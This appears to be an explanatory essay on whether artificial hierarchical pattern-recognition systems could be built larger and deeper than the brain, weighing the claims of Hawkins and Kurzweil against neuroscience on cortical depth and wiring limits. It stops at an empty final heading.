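# Larger and deeper than a brain: the limits to scaling hierarchical pattern-recognition systems

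## The claim that machines could outgrow the brain's hierarchy

In a hierarchical pattern-recognition system, units at each level detect patterns in the outputs of units below them. The two main examples are the neocortex and the deep neural network. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and according to some theories it works this way. Deep neural networks are the kind of program behind present-day image recognition and language models.

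A human cortex has to fit inside a skull, run on the energy a body can spare, and send its signals along slow nerve fibres. Computers do not have those limits. Some writers have concluded that engineers could build a hierarchy much larger and deeper than the brain's, and that such a machine would solve problems no person can. Jeff Hawkins and Ray Kurzweil have each made this case at length in a popular book.

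### Edges, letters, words, sentences

In a hierarchical system that reads printed English, the lowest units respond to edges, each to a short piece of contour at one place and one angle. On the next level, the unit for a capital A becomes active when two slanting strokes and a crossbar are present in the right arrangement. A word unit becomes active when the right letter units do so in the right order, and a sentence unit responds to word units in the same way. Only the edge units receive input directly from the page, so the unit for "cat" receives only the outputs of letter units.

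This arrangement saves a great deal of storage. A system that stored every word as a separate set of strokes would have to store the shape of the A again for each word that contains one. In the hierarchy, all those words share a single set of letter units, and because these units already recognize letters in different typefaces, the word units don't have to handle that variation. Hawkins and Kurzweil both add signals from higher units to lower ones. If a stain covers one letter of a long word, the other letters partly activate the word unit, which then makes the missing letter's unit easier to activate.

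Depth is the number of processing stages that must run one after another between input and output. The reading system has a depth of four because each stage after the first needs the output of the one below it. Letter units, for example, cannot settle until the edge units have finished. Width is the number of units that work in parallel at one stage. A wider system could hold more words or more alphabets, while a deeper one could have units for things made of sentences, such as an argument or the plot of a story.

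### Hawkins: more levels, deeper patterns

Jeff Hawkins founded the handheld-computer companies Palm Computing and Handspring before he turned to brain theory, and he wrote his book with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee. Hawkins and Blakeslee, in *On Intelligence* (2004), describe the cortex as a memory that stores the structure of the world and uses it to predict what will happen next. Every region, whether it handles vision, touch or language, runs the same basic procedure, and the regions form a hierarchy that mirrors the nested structure of the world. (Hawkins later shifted some of this weight away from the upper levels: in IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex* he argues that every region learns models of whole objects.)

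According to the book's eighth chapter, four properties of brainlike machines would improve exponentially: speed, capacity, replicability (engineers can copy a trained machine, whereas each child starts from nothing) and new senses. Memory chips and hard disks had improved this way, but batteries and robot arms had not.

The book argues that silicon is a million times faster than neurons, since neurons work in milliseconds and silicon in nanoseconds. At that ratio, ten seconds of machine time would equal ten million seconds of human time, or nearly four months, though the book more cautiously equates them with a month of thought. It also concedes that a machine would have to slow down to talk to a person or turn the pages of a book.

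Hawkins and Blakeslee name three biological factors that have limited the size of the brain: the infant's skull has to pass through the mother's pelvis, the brain uses around 20 percent of the body's oxygen at about 2 percent of its weight, and neurons are slow. They argue that machine designers face none of these limits and so can build memory systems of any size. Designers could enlarge the regions of the hierarchy, which would let the machine remember more detail or perceive more finely. They could attach new senses, each with its own hierarchy. They could also add levels, which Hawkins and Blakeslee expect to bring deeper understanding, meaning the ability to detect higher-order patterns. A few pages later, they imagine many intelligent machines around the globe joined into one grand hierarchy and write that "Larger hierarchies learn deeper patterns and see more complex analogies."

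The chapter gives examples of these harder problems. A large cortex-like memory would receive input from weather sensors placed every fifty miles or so across a continent, as the brain does from a retina. It might discover more patterns like El Niño, which meteorologists identified only in the 1960s. Other machines might predict how proteins fold, or handle spaces of many dimensions as easily as people handle three.

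Hawkins and Blakeslee allow that there may be an upper limit. A very large memory might become too cluttered to be useful, or fail as it neared some theoretical bound. They doubt that the human brain is anywhere near such a bound, because it grew large very recently in evolutionary time and nothing suggests that it has reached a stable maximum. The units also need enough wiring between them, and a lecture outline of the chapter from Montana State University lists connectivity alongside capacity as a requirement.

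### Kurzweil: 300 million recognisers, and then a trillion

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who developed speech recognition systems in the 1980s and 1990s, reached a similar conclusion from a count. In an interview with himself on the "About the Author" page of the website for his 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*, he describes the cortex as a self-organising hierarchy of pattern recognisers. The simplest respond to features such as the crossbar of a capital A, and the highest to irony, beauty and humour. The recognisers exchange probabilities, and the hierarchy is built by the cortex from experience rather than being present at birth.

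Kurzweil puts the number of recognisers at about 300 million. In a Fortune interview (O'Keefe, 2013, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*), he explains that the cortex repeats one module of roughly 100 neurons, and that each module is a recogniser. Life Club's *How to Create a Mind Summary and Review*, a third-party digest of his book, gives the cortex half a million columns of 60,000 neurons each, or 30 billion neurons in total. Dividing that by 100 gives 300 million recognisers. The total of 30 billion agrees with Hawkins's figure in IEEE Spectrum, but the number of recognisers also depends on the assumption that about 100 neurons make one recogniser.

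Kurzweil (2013), in *How to Make a Mind*, an excerpt from the book, treats the brain's number of pattern recognisers as a ceiling, the most that evolution could fit into a skull even after giving humans a large forehead. He argues that people cannot enlarge their frontal lobes by a factor of a thousand, or even by a tenth, but could connect their brains to additional cortex running on remote computers, and then "there will be no natural limits". He writes of billions or trillions of recognisers; a trillion would be more than three thousand times the number in a brain. Speaking to O'Keefe, he imagines someone using ten billion of them for a few seconds during a difficult search.

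He argues that when early humans acquired more cortex, the increase in quantity produced a change in quality, and language, art, science and technology followed. He expects another expansion to have a comparable effect. He also thinks that people already feel the limits of their brains in the time it takes to read a book or learn a language, and that adults have to forget things to make room for new ones.

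The number of recognisers doesn't determine how many levels they form, so adding more could make the hierarchy wider without making it deeper. Kurzweil expects depth to come slowly because, he says, a hierarchical system, biological or digital, learns only one level at a time, or two at most. He would therefore begin with networks already trained on speech, print and grammar, and have the machine go through the same documents repeatedly, gaining a conceptual level with each pass. He was less worried about hardware. The *How to Create a Mind* interview puts the speed needed to match a brain's function at about $10^{14}$ calculations per second, a hundredth of the speed he gives for the fastest supercomputer of the day.

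### The vocabulary of neural networks

Hawkins and Blakeslee thought the neural networks of their day had too little to do with what the brain does, and Kurzweil preferred hierarchical hidden Markov models, a statistical method that infers a chain of unobserved states from a signal such as speech. But the hierarchies that engineers went on to enlarge were deep neural networks, and most experience with larger and deeper machines comes from them.

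A neural network consists of layers, and a layer is a set of units that work side by side on the same input. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function $f$, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. For a whole layer, with input $x$, this is

$$y = f(Wx + b)$$

where $W$ holds the weights and $b$ the constants. Those adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units has 1,001,000 of them. A parameter is roughly comparable to the strength of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, and IEEE Spectrum gives the human cortex more than 100 trillion synapses.

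Without the function $f$, a network with any number of layers could compute only what a single layer can. Two layers in a row, for example, would compute $W_2(W_1x)$, which equals $(W_2W_1)x$, so a single layer with the weights $W_2W_1$ could replace them.

In a residual network each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. If $x_k$ is what enters layer $k$, then

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + F_k(x_k)$$

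and a layer whose correction $F_k$ is close to zero passes its input on almost unchanged. A residual network can therefore have many more layers than it has distinct steps of processing. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, follow this design. A transformer receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position in the row draw information from other positions, and a further step then processes each position separately. When the model takes in a text, it handles all the positions of one layer in parallel, but the layers themselves have to run in sequence.

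Training sets a network's parameters, which start out random. The training program runs the network on examples, measures its error, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The average error of the model's predictions is called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The value of $-\ln p$ is about 1.39 for a probability of one quarter, 0.69 for one half, and zero for a prediction that was certain and correct. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict the loss from the size of a network and the amount of data. A lower loss means better prediction on average, but finding out whether the model can also solve harder problems takes separate tests.

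A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The layer of 1,000 units above needs about a million multiplications and a million additions for each input, or about two million FLOP. Researchers state the amount of computation used in training as a total number of FLOP. That total doesn't show how many operations must be performed in sequence, which can differ tenfold between two networks with the same total.

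### The argument in four premises

Neither book lays its argument out step by step. Put in order, it needs four premises.

1. The cortex owes its abilities to hierarchical pattern recognition. Neuroscientists would have to show that the regions of the cortex really form a series of levels, and that what people can understand depends on that series.
2. Biology caps the size and depth of the cortex's hierarchy. The evidence would have to show that the skull, the energy supply or slow nerve fibres stopped its growth, and not that further growth would have brought no benefit.
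3. A larger and deeper hierarchy would solve harder problems. There would have to be problems that defeat a smaller or shallower system however well it is trained, and the added units and levels would have to learn to solve them in practice.
4. Engineers can build machines without the caps. They would have to get the same kind of processing to work in hardware, and no other limit, such as heat or the delay of signals across a large machine, could stop them at a similar size.

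The consequences would depend on which assumption failed. If the cortex turned out to be only loosely hierarchical, machines might still gain from size and depth, but they would not be enlarged versions of the human brain. If larger and deeper hierarchies did not solve harder problems, machines would gain very little from not having to fit inside a skull.

The AI researcher Goertzel (2004), responding to Hawkins's book in *On Biological and Digital Intelligence*, traces the claim that engineers can do without the caps to a philosophical view. On this view, a mind is a set of patterns in a physical system, so any sufficiently flexible system could carry one. Goertzel shares the view and, like Hawkins, expects that engineers can use the brain's principles without copying the brain in detail. But Hawkins seems to him to expect an algorithm that programmers could move from cortex to software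 nearly unchanged. Goertzel suspects that the brain's algorithms are specialised to neural tissue, and that efficient software would need quite different ones to carry out the same basic processes.

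## How deep the brain's hierarchy is

The depth of the brain's hierarchy depends on what one counts. Anatomists count levels, the ranks of cortical areas from those nearest the eye upwards. Reaction times limit the number of serial steps, the neurons that can fire one after another before a person responds. A signal can go round the same circuit several times, which adds steps but no levels. The two counts seem to differ about tenfold in the brain, though they would be about equal if signals only travelled upwards.

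Premise 1 also needs the cortex's abilities to depend on its levels, and on that point neuroscientists disagree.

### Ten levels in the visual cortex

The usual starting point is the macaque, a monkey whose eyesight rivals a human's in many ways. Felleman and Van Essen (1991), in *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*, gathered reports of 305 connections among 32 cortical areas involved in vision. That is 31 percent of the 992 connections that would exist if every area sent fibres to every other, and they expected the true share to be nearer 40 percent. At least 242 of the connections form pairs that run in both directions, so a list of connections doesn't show which areas are higher in the hierarchy.

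Felleman and Van Essen inferred the direction of a connection from the layers in which its fibres start and end. The cortex is a sheet with six layers of cells, which are unrelated to the layers of an artificial network. In 1979, Rockland and Pandya noticed that fibres running one way between two areas tend to start in the upper layers and end in layer 4, while fibres running the other way tend to start in both deep and upper layers and end outside layer 4. They suggested that the first pattern marks forward connections and the second marks feedback connections. Felleman and Van Essen also treated fibres that end evenly across the layers as links between areas of equal rank.

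To see these patterns, anatomists inject a tracer that travels along the fibres and labels either their endings or the cells they come from. Felleman and Van Essen inferred direction from the starting layers only if more than 70 percent of the labelled cells were in the upper layers or more than 70 percent were in the deep layers. They treated a more even mixture as compatible with any direction.

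An area then had to go above every area that sent it forward fibres and below every area that sent it feedback. V1, the primary visual cortex, had no visual area beneath it, so it went at the bottom, and V2, with only V1 beneath it, went on the second level. Felleman and Van Essen placed each area as low as its connections allowed and arrived at ten levels of cortex. The total is 14 if you include the retina and its relay station in the thalamus at the bottom, and the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus, which lie beyond the visual areas, at the top.

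The count of ten levels is less certain than the order of the areas. A 1983 scheme had six levels for 13 areas, and a 1985 scheme had seven levels for 17. About a tenth of the pathways and relationships don't fit the 1991 scheme neatly, and Felleman and Van Essen left open whether the cortex really has exceptions or the anatomical data were noisy. Hilgetag and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 1996 and confirmed a strong hierarchical order, but they found 150,000 arrangements that fitted equally well. The data come from monkeys and mostly concern vision, so they can't show how many levels are involved in human language or abstract thought, the abilities that Hawkins and Kurzweil most want to extend.

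Signals can skip some of the ten levels. The average connection in the macaque map crosses 1.8 levels, and a few cross as many as seven. V1 sends fibres to V3 on the third level, and V3 sends fibres straight to areas on the tenth, so a signal can cross the whole hierarchy with a single relay. A signal that moved 1.8 levels at a time would pass through five or six stages.

### A hundred steps in half a second

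The speed of neurons sets a separate limit. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) point out in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* that people can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron works on a scale of a few milliseconds, so the brain must solve the problem in about a hundred steps. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps and were much less general.

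Hawkins made this "hundred-step rule" part of his case in *On Intelligence*. *EPS Review #135*, a review of the book, gives his figures as half a second to recognise a cat in a picture and 5 milliseconds for a synapse to fire and reset:

$$\frac{500\ \text{ms}}{5\ \text{ms per neuron}} = 100\ \text{neurons in a row}$$

Another reader's summary, *On Hawkins on Intelligence*, repeats Hawkins's comparison with a computer, where a hundred instructions are barely enough to move one character on the display.

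The figure is on the high side, because the eye and the muscles that give the answer take up part of the half second. If each neuron took 10 milliseconds instead of 5, the chain would shrink to 50. But the rule limits only the length of the chain. Feldman and colleagues put the number of neurons in the human brain at about $10^{11}$, and huge numbers of them can work in parallel at each step. They also argue that a neuron can pass on only a few bits at a time, so it can't send a complicated structure to the next neuron. Most of the critical information therefore has to lie in the pattern of connections.

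Slow thought allows many more steps. At 5 milliseconds a step, a person who spends an hour on a proof has time for 720,000 in a row. Nobody thinks the cortex has 720,000 levels, so nearly all of those steps must reuse circuits.

### Repeated passes

Divided among ten levels, the hundred steps in a quick glance leave time for signals to pass through about ten neurons in a row at each level, or to travel up and down the hierarchy several times. Neuroscientists use the term "recurrence" for signals returning to neurons they have already passed through.

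Feldman and colleagues built a small model of the Necker cube that shows what signals sent back down the hierarchy could do. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that people see from one side and then, after a moment, from the other. The model's 26 units, joined by 138 links, stand for the corners, the lines and the two possible cubes. Units that belong to the same view excite each other in both directions, and each unit inhibits the competing unit in the other view. Activity goes back and forth until all the units of one view are fully active and those of the other are at their minimum, so a corner unit doesn't decide the view alone and pass its answer up. The model has at most three kinds of unit, however many rounds it needs to settle.

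*A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks* (Lee, Baracco and colleagues, 2026) cites 2019 work by Kar and colleagues as showing that local recurrent circuits in the brain's ventral stream, the series of visual areas that deals with recognising objects, improve the processing of hard cases. If so, the brain can deal with a hard image by working on it for longer, using the levels it already has.

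Repetition can replace levels only up to a point. Using ten stages five times gives a chain of fifty steps, but with only the connections of ten stages, which have to be useful on every pass. Fifty separate stages could do something different at each step. Engineers can also build loops into artificial networks, so they face the same choice between more levels and more passes.

### The shallow brain hypothesis

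Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru argue in *How deep is the brain?* (2023) that a diagram of cortical levels leaves out some of the brain's most important wiring. Every cortical area, high or low, also exchanges signals directly with structures beneath the cortex. These include the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses and between cortical areas; the striatum, which takes part in learning from reward; and brainstem centres that control movement. V1 and an area in the frontal lobe are each one connection away from a brainstem centre. Suzuki and colleagues therefore describe the entire cortex as "essentially one giant layer" that supplies input to the movement centres below.

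They support this with experiments on cells in layer 5 of the cortex, which send fibres down to subcortical structures. Tang and Higley found that animals needed such cells in V1 to learn to blink at a visual cue. Takahashi and colleagues found that the equivalent cells in the primary touch area were crucial for detecting a touch on the whiskers. In both experiments, the direct output of these lowest areas mattered for behaviour, whereas on a strict hierarchical view they would only prepare material for the areas above them. Several visual areas on different levels also respond almost simultaneously to a briefly shown stimulus, which is hard to explain if each needs input from the one below before it can respond.

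With this arrangement, the brain could use V1's output immediately for a decision that depends on the angle of a line, without sending that detail up through every level. For a decision that depends on both a line and a face, structures below the cortex could combine the outputs of a low and a high cortical area. Learning would also be simpler in some cases, because the brain could strengthen the link between a useful cortical output and the striatum instead of adjusting connections throughout the hierarchy.

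The hypothesis allows for more hierarchy than its name suggests. Suzuki and colleagues accept that higher visual areas represent more abstract features, with edges low down, simple shapes in the middle and faces near the top. They also accept that hierarchical inference is useful and that the cortex uses it. In their account, the slow hierarchical route handles much of the processing while an animal learns something new, and the layer 5 cells gradually take over and do it faster. They reject the assumption that a signal has to reach the top before it can affect thought or action.

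The older evidence for levels also still holds. Neurons in higher visual areas respond to larger parts of the visual field and tend to respond later. Artificial deep networks can predict the responses of cortical neurons, which many researchers take as a sign that the cortex is hierarchical too, although Suzuki and colleagues cite later work suggesting that earlier studies overestimated the match. Their own argument from machine learning is weak. They note that networks with one visible and one hidden layer can do about as well as deep ones on some standard tests, but their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a network can read single digits without being able to do much else.

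The largest gap in the hypothesis is how the brain selects among the cortex's outputs. If the human cortex has about 100,000 columns (small vertical blocks of tissue), and all of them can send output to the centres below, something has to choose among them. Suzuki and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, do this by inhibiting the outputs that should not have an effect. They acknowledge that the computational principles of such a system are still largely unknown.

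### A simulation with a long and a short route

Lee and colleagues, who include two of the hypothesis's three originators, built a working model of part of it. They used an eye-movement task that people and monkeys do. A bar appears on the screen, followed by two squares of different brightness. The correct response is to look at the brighter square if the bar was horizontal (a prosaccade) and the darker one if it was vertical (an antisaccade). The antisaccade requires suppressing the near-reflex to look at the brighter square.

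The model processes the screen through two parallel routes. The cortical route is a small deep network that identifies the bar, stores the result, and later combines it with the position of the brighter square. The subcortical route has a single hidden layer of 16 units and receives only the brightness of the two squares. When the cortical route detects the antisaccade bar, it shuts down the subcortical route. The first motor unit to pass a fixed threshold determines where the model looks.

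The model responded correctly on nearly every trial. It took an average of 189 milliseconds for a prosaccade and 241 for an antisaccade, compared with measured times of 179 and 231 milliseconds. On prosaccade trials, the short route reached the threshold first. If each neuron takes 5 milliseconds, the measured times allow at most 36 neurons in a row for a prosaccade and 46 for an antisaccade.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Lee and colleagues set the time constant of the units at 100 milliseconds, which fixes the overall time scale. The difference between the two kinds of trial comes from the architecture, but they designed the architecture to produce it. The short route receives no input from the bar, and they built in the inhibition that silences that route on antisaccade trials. They also wired by hand the step that combines the rule with the position of the brighter square,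 so the model didn't have to learn it. That step is the most interesting part of the task because the same square requires opposite movements under the two rules.

A second version used a predictive coding network for the cortex, in which higher layers predict the activity of lower ones and learn from the errors. Lee and colleagues sorted its prosaccade trials by difficulty and report that the short route led on easy trials and the cortical route on most hard ones. This result bears most directly on premise 1. But their text defines difficulty as the absolute difference in brightness between the squares, which, taken literally, would make the most distinct pair the hardest. The result deserves some caution until that is clarified.

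EBRAINS's *Researchers simulate novel brain architecture for fast and flexible decision-making*, a news item about the model, suggests that current AI may be missing an important principle of how the brain works. The model's task, a choice between two squares on a screen of 16 by 32 pixels, is weak evidence for that. Lesion studies in macaques, cited by Lee and colleagues, give better support for the division of labour between the short route and the cortex. They indicate that antisaccades require cortical areas and prosaccades don't. This favours hierarchy to some extent, since the short route is enough for the reflex but the cortex is needed when a rule has to override it. However, the studies don't show that all levels of the cortex are needed.

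### What one neuron can do

Each level in the macaque map is a whole cortical area, and each step in the hundred-step rule is a single neuron. Areas and neurons are both more complex than a unit in an artificial network. A cortical neuron receives its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, which can process signals before they reach the cell body. Suzuki and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, which found that a deep network with five to eight layers can approximate a single pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex.

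Each area also has some depth within it. A column has on the order of 10,000 cells, and in one common description of its wiring, signals enter at layer 4, pass to layers 2 and 3, and then go on to layers 5 and 6. Suzuki and colleagues call this a "mini-hierarchy". They also mention other pathways that don't follow this order, and columns contain loops.

These figures can be converted very roughly into layers of an artificial network. One trip up the macaque's visual cortex, with ten levels, three stages per level and five to eight network layers per neuron, would correspond to between 150 and 240 layers. A chain of a hundred neurons would correspond to 500 to 800. Both ranges are probably too high, because signals often skip levels and some uses of a neuron may need fewer than the five to eight layers that were enough to imitate one.

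Even so, if the conversion is anywhere near right, a single pass through the visual cortex is deeper than a network of a hundred layers. Some image-recognition networks have more layers than that, roughly ten times the number of levels in the macaque map. Engineers would therefore have passed the monkey's depth long ago if a level of cortex did no more than a layer of such a network.

### Many models in place of one ladder

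Hawkins's later view, called the Thousand Brains theory, is that every region of the cortex models whole objects. In *A Thousand Brains*, he proposes that the brain holds multiple models of the world and keeps adjusting them using signals from the senses. Many columns would do this in parallel. A column that receives touch from a fingertip could have its own model of a coffee cup, and so could one that receives part of the image of the cup. The brain would recognise the cup when enough of these models agreed.

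Like Suzuki and colleagues' shallow brain hypothesis, Hawkins's theory gives a single column much more to do than a layer-by-layer account would. But Suzuki and colleagues keep the progression from edges to faces and have structures below the cortex combine the results, whereas Hawkins proposes that even a column low in the hierarchy can represent the whole object.

*On Intelligence* predicted that additional levels would bring deeper understanding. But if columns already model whole objects, additional columns would bring more models, or models of more things, and it is much less clear what an additional level would contribute. There could still be a case for building a larger system, but the case for building a deeper one would lose much of its support from the brain.

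### Recognising patterns and thinking

The psychologist Gary Marcus raised a different objection in 2012, that pattern recognition is only part of thought. Even a perfectly ordered hierarchy of recognisers wouldn't explain what people do with what they recognise, such as following a rule, planning a journey or working out what would happen if a premise were false.

The eye-movement model illustrates the point. Its networks learned to recognise the bar and the brighter square, but Lee and colleagues had to add a memory for the rule and a fixed circuit to apply it before the model could choose the correct movement. A defender of Kurzweil could reply that the circuit is also a recogniser, which detects the pattern "vertical bar, left square brighter" and moves the eyes right in response. That reply works for four combinations of rule and square, but it is less convincing when there are too many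 combinations to store, as in arithmetic or in sentences nobody has heard before. If every computation counts as recognising a pattern, the claim that the cortex is a pattern recogniser no longer rules anything out.

Marcus's objection doesn't show that a hierarchy can't reason. A hierarchy with recurrence and memory could hold an intermediate result and work on it again, and the long chains of steps in slow thought suggest that people do something similar. But the ability to reason would then come partly from memory and repetition, which adding recognisers or levels wouldn't necessarily improve.

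### What premise 1 can bear

For vision, premise 1 holds up fairly well. The areas have an order, features become more abstract along it, and even the main critics of deep hierarchies agree that the cortex uses this arrangement. The premise can't support the stronger idea that people understand as much as they do because their cortex has so many levels. The macaque map doesn't link the ability to follow an argument to an eleventh or twelfth level, and the brain has other ways to get more out of the levels it has, including loops, shortcuts and complicated neurons.

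The brain is therefore a useful example of a working hierarchy, but a poor guide to how much an extra level would help. Researchers can't add a level to a monkey's brain and test whether the monkey solves harder problems, as they can with an artificial network.

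## What limits the size of a brain

Premise 2 is that biology limits the size and depth of the cortex's hierarchy. Hawkins and Blakeslee attributed this limit to the size of the mother's pelvis, the brain's need for oxygen, and the slowness of neurons. Biologists who compare the brains of different species tend to emphasise wiring more. A larger brain has to devote more of its volume to the fibres between its parts, and signals take longer to cross it. Two estimates based on these wiring constraints put the best size for a brain like ours at two to three times its present volume.

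### Why wiring outgrows computing tissue

Gray matter contains the cell bodies of neurons, most of the synapses and the short local fibres, so it does most of the computing. White matter consists of the long fibres that connect distant regions. Myelin, a fatty insulation, coats many of these fibres and speeds up their signals.

If each of $U$ units sends a fibre to every other unit, the number of fibres is

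$$C = U(U-1)$$

Ten units need 90 fibres, twenty need 380, and a thousand need 999,000. Doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the number of fibres. The fibres also have to be longer because they cross a larger brain.

Real brains don't connect everything to everything, but their wiring still grows faster than the rest. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, gives the figures for monkeys, apes and humans. Across these species, the volume of gray matter grows as brain volume to the power 0.985, and white matter as brain volume to the power 1.241. For a brain of twice the volume, that means

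$$2^{0.985} \approx 1.98 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{1.241} \approx 2.36$$

so gray matter slightly less than doubles while white matter grows 2.36 times. White matter makes up 9 percent of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35 percent in humans. If the trend continued, it would fill about half of a 3,000 cubic centimetre brain, roughly twice the size of ours.

Even with this much white matter, a larger brain is less well connected than a smaller one. Suppose that 1.98 times as much gray matter contains 1.98 times as many units, each connected to the same share of the others as before. There would be about 3.9 times as many fibres, each about 1.26 times as long, so at the same fibre thickness white matter would have to grow nearly fivefold. It grows less than half as much, so each unit in a larger brain must connect to a smaller share of the others, even though fibres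 take up more of the brain's volume. Hofman estimates that a module of the human cortex connects directly to about a thousand others.

The amount of white matter needed to connect a given number of neurons also differs between groups of animals. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports that in rodents white matter grows with about the square of the number of neurons, partly because the fibres get thicker. A rodent cortex with twice as many neurons would need about four times as much white matter.

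### Fewer links mean more steps

A brain that saves on fibres pays for it in relays. If each element connects to $I$ others, a signal can reach $I$ elements in one step, about $I^2$ in two steps and about $I^3$ in three. To be able to reach any of $M$ elements it needs about

$$P = \frac{\log M}{\log I}$$

steps in a row. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick (1995), in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, use this formula to compare three imaginary brains. Each has $10^{15}$ synapses, which they treat as the elements to be reached. A synapse takes 2 milliseconds to pass on a signal, and fibres carry signals at 10 metres per second.

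| Links per element | Steps in a row | Diameter | Time at synapses | Time in fibres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| $10^{15}$ (all) | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

The brain with two links per element is tiny, but synapses cause most of its delay. The fully connected brain needs only one step, but it is as wide as a football pitch is long and takes ten seconds to respond. If diameter grows with the cube root of the number of paths, as Cochrane and colleagues say, it would be even wider, at more than 400 metres. The brain in the middle row resembles a human brain and is the only one with equal synapse and fibre delays. Cochrane and colleagues conclude that about 10,000 links per element is a compromise between synapse speed and fibre speed, and that the best number would be different for other hardware.

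The steps in this table are relays between any two points, so they aren't the same as the levels of a hierarchy. But they show that size and the number of serial steps are linked in a brain. As a brain grows and its connections become sparser, more signals have to go through intermediaries.

### Thicker fibres and longer distances

Thicker fibres carry signals faster, so a large brain could try to make up for its longer distances by thickening them. But thicker fibres also take up more room, which pushes the regions they connect further apart. The corpus callosum, for example, is the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, if it grew enough to keep larger brains as well connected and as quick as smaller ones, it would push the two halves so far apart that any improvement would be cancelled.

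Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, work this out for a simple model brain. Each of $N$ neurons sends one long fibre of diameter $D$ to some distant place. The average length of a fibre, $L$, is about the width of the brain, and if the fibres make up most of its volume $V$, then

$$V \approx N L D^2 \quad\text{and}\quad L \approx V^{1/3}, \quad\text{so}\quad L \approx \sqrt{N}\,D$$

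In a myelinated fibre, speed is proportional to diameter, with a constant $B$ of about 5 metres per second for each micrometre. The delay is length divided by speed:

$$T \approx \frac{\sqrt{N}\,D}{B\,D} = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{B}$$

Fibres twice as thick carry signals twice as fast, but across a brain twice as wide, so the diameter cancels out and the delay depends only on the number of neurons. It is about 20 milliseconds for $10^{10}$ neurons, roughly the number in the human cortex, and about 0.6 milliseconds for a mouse with $10^7$. Wen and Chklovskii regard such figures as reliable only to within a factor of about ten. They also point out that thicker long fibres do shorten the delay while gray matter still takes up much of the space.

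Cochrane and colleagues are a little more optimistic about thickening fibres. They calculate that quadrupling a brain's volume to make room for thicker fibres would speed it up by about 25 percent, or 15 percent after allowing for extra blood vessels. However, their calculation includes only the first increase in volume. The fibres would then have to be longer to cross the larger brain, and the added length would take up still more space. In Wen and Chklovskii's formula, this second increase removes the gain.

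At 20 milliseconds per crossing, a signal can cross the brain at most 25 times in half a second, even if synapses add no delay. By the formula, a brain with four times as many neurons would need 40 milliseconds per crossing, which leaves time for only 12. If the levels of its hierarchy were far apart, the larger brain would therefore get through fewer levels in a quick glance.

Connecting every neuron directly to every other would be far worse. In a local network of unmyelinated fibres, signal speed grows only with roughly the square root of the fibre's diameter, and beyond a certain thickness the swelling of the network adds more delay than the faster signals save. If the tolerable delay is about a millisecond, Wen and Chklovskii find that at most about 10,000 neurons can all be within direct reach of each other, which is roughly one cortical column. A whole human cortex connected this way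 would have delays of several seconds. They think the need to limit delays also explains why white matter is separate from gray. Long fibres running through the local circuits would push neighbouring neurons apart, and thickening the local fibres couldn't make up for the added delay.

As brains grew larger, evolution thickened only a few fibres. Hofman cites a 2008 study by Wang and colleagues in which the fastest fibres crossed the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, whatever the size of the brain. But according to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, the average diameter of long fibres rises only weakly with brain size, and mostly because of the thickest 5 percent. Large brains therefore seem to send a small share of their signals quickly and the rest more slowly. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* raises the possibility that the long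 delays of thin fibres are useful.

### Connections in 14 primates

Brain scans support the prediction that larger brains are more sparsely connected. In *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021) compared 14 primate species, from the galago, with a cerebrum of 2.6 cubic centimetres, to humans, with an average of 905. They divided each hemisphere into 50 regions of about equal size and used a form of MRI that tracks water diffusing along nerve fibres to find which regions were directly connected.

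In the galago, 52 percent of the possible connections existed, compared with 31 to 37 percent in the great apes, including humans. Larger brains also had a smaller proportion of connections that were long relative to the length of the brain. The shortest connections made up 36 percent of the total in the galago, 41 percent in chimpanzees and 60 percent in humans. The corpus callosum is also smaller relative to the cortex in larger brains. Each square centimetre of it serves 90 square centimetres of cortex in a galago and 211 in a human.

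The method misses some fibres and detects others that don't exist, and for half a dozen of the species Ardesch and colleagues had only one dead animal's brain. They also cite work that found overall connectivity to be much the same across mammals, with weaker links between the hemispheres offset by stronger ones within them. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* (Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues, 2014) similarly found, in a study of 138 people, that those with larger brains had clearly more connections within each hemisphere but only marginally more between the two.

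Larger brains also have more distinct cortical areas, and their two hemispheres differ more. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that this is mostly a way of coping with the wiring problem, because neurons with similar functions need fewer long fibres when they are grouped together. If he is right, these differences need not mean greater sophistication or a taller hierarchy. The long fibres that remain appear to be valuable. In studies the magazine describes, people with more direct routes between brain areas had higher IQs and better working memories.

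### The best size for a brain

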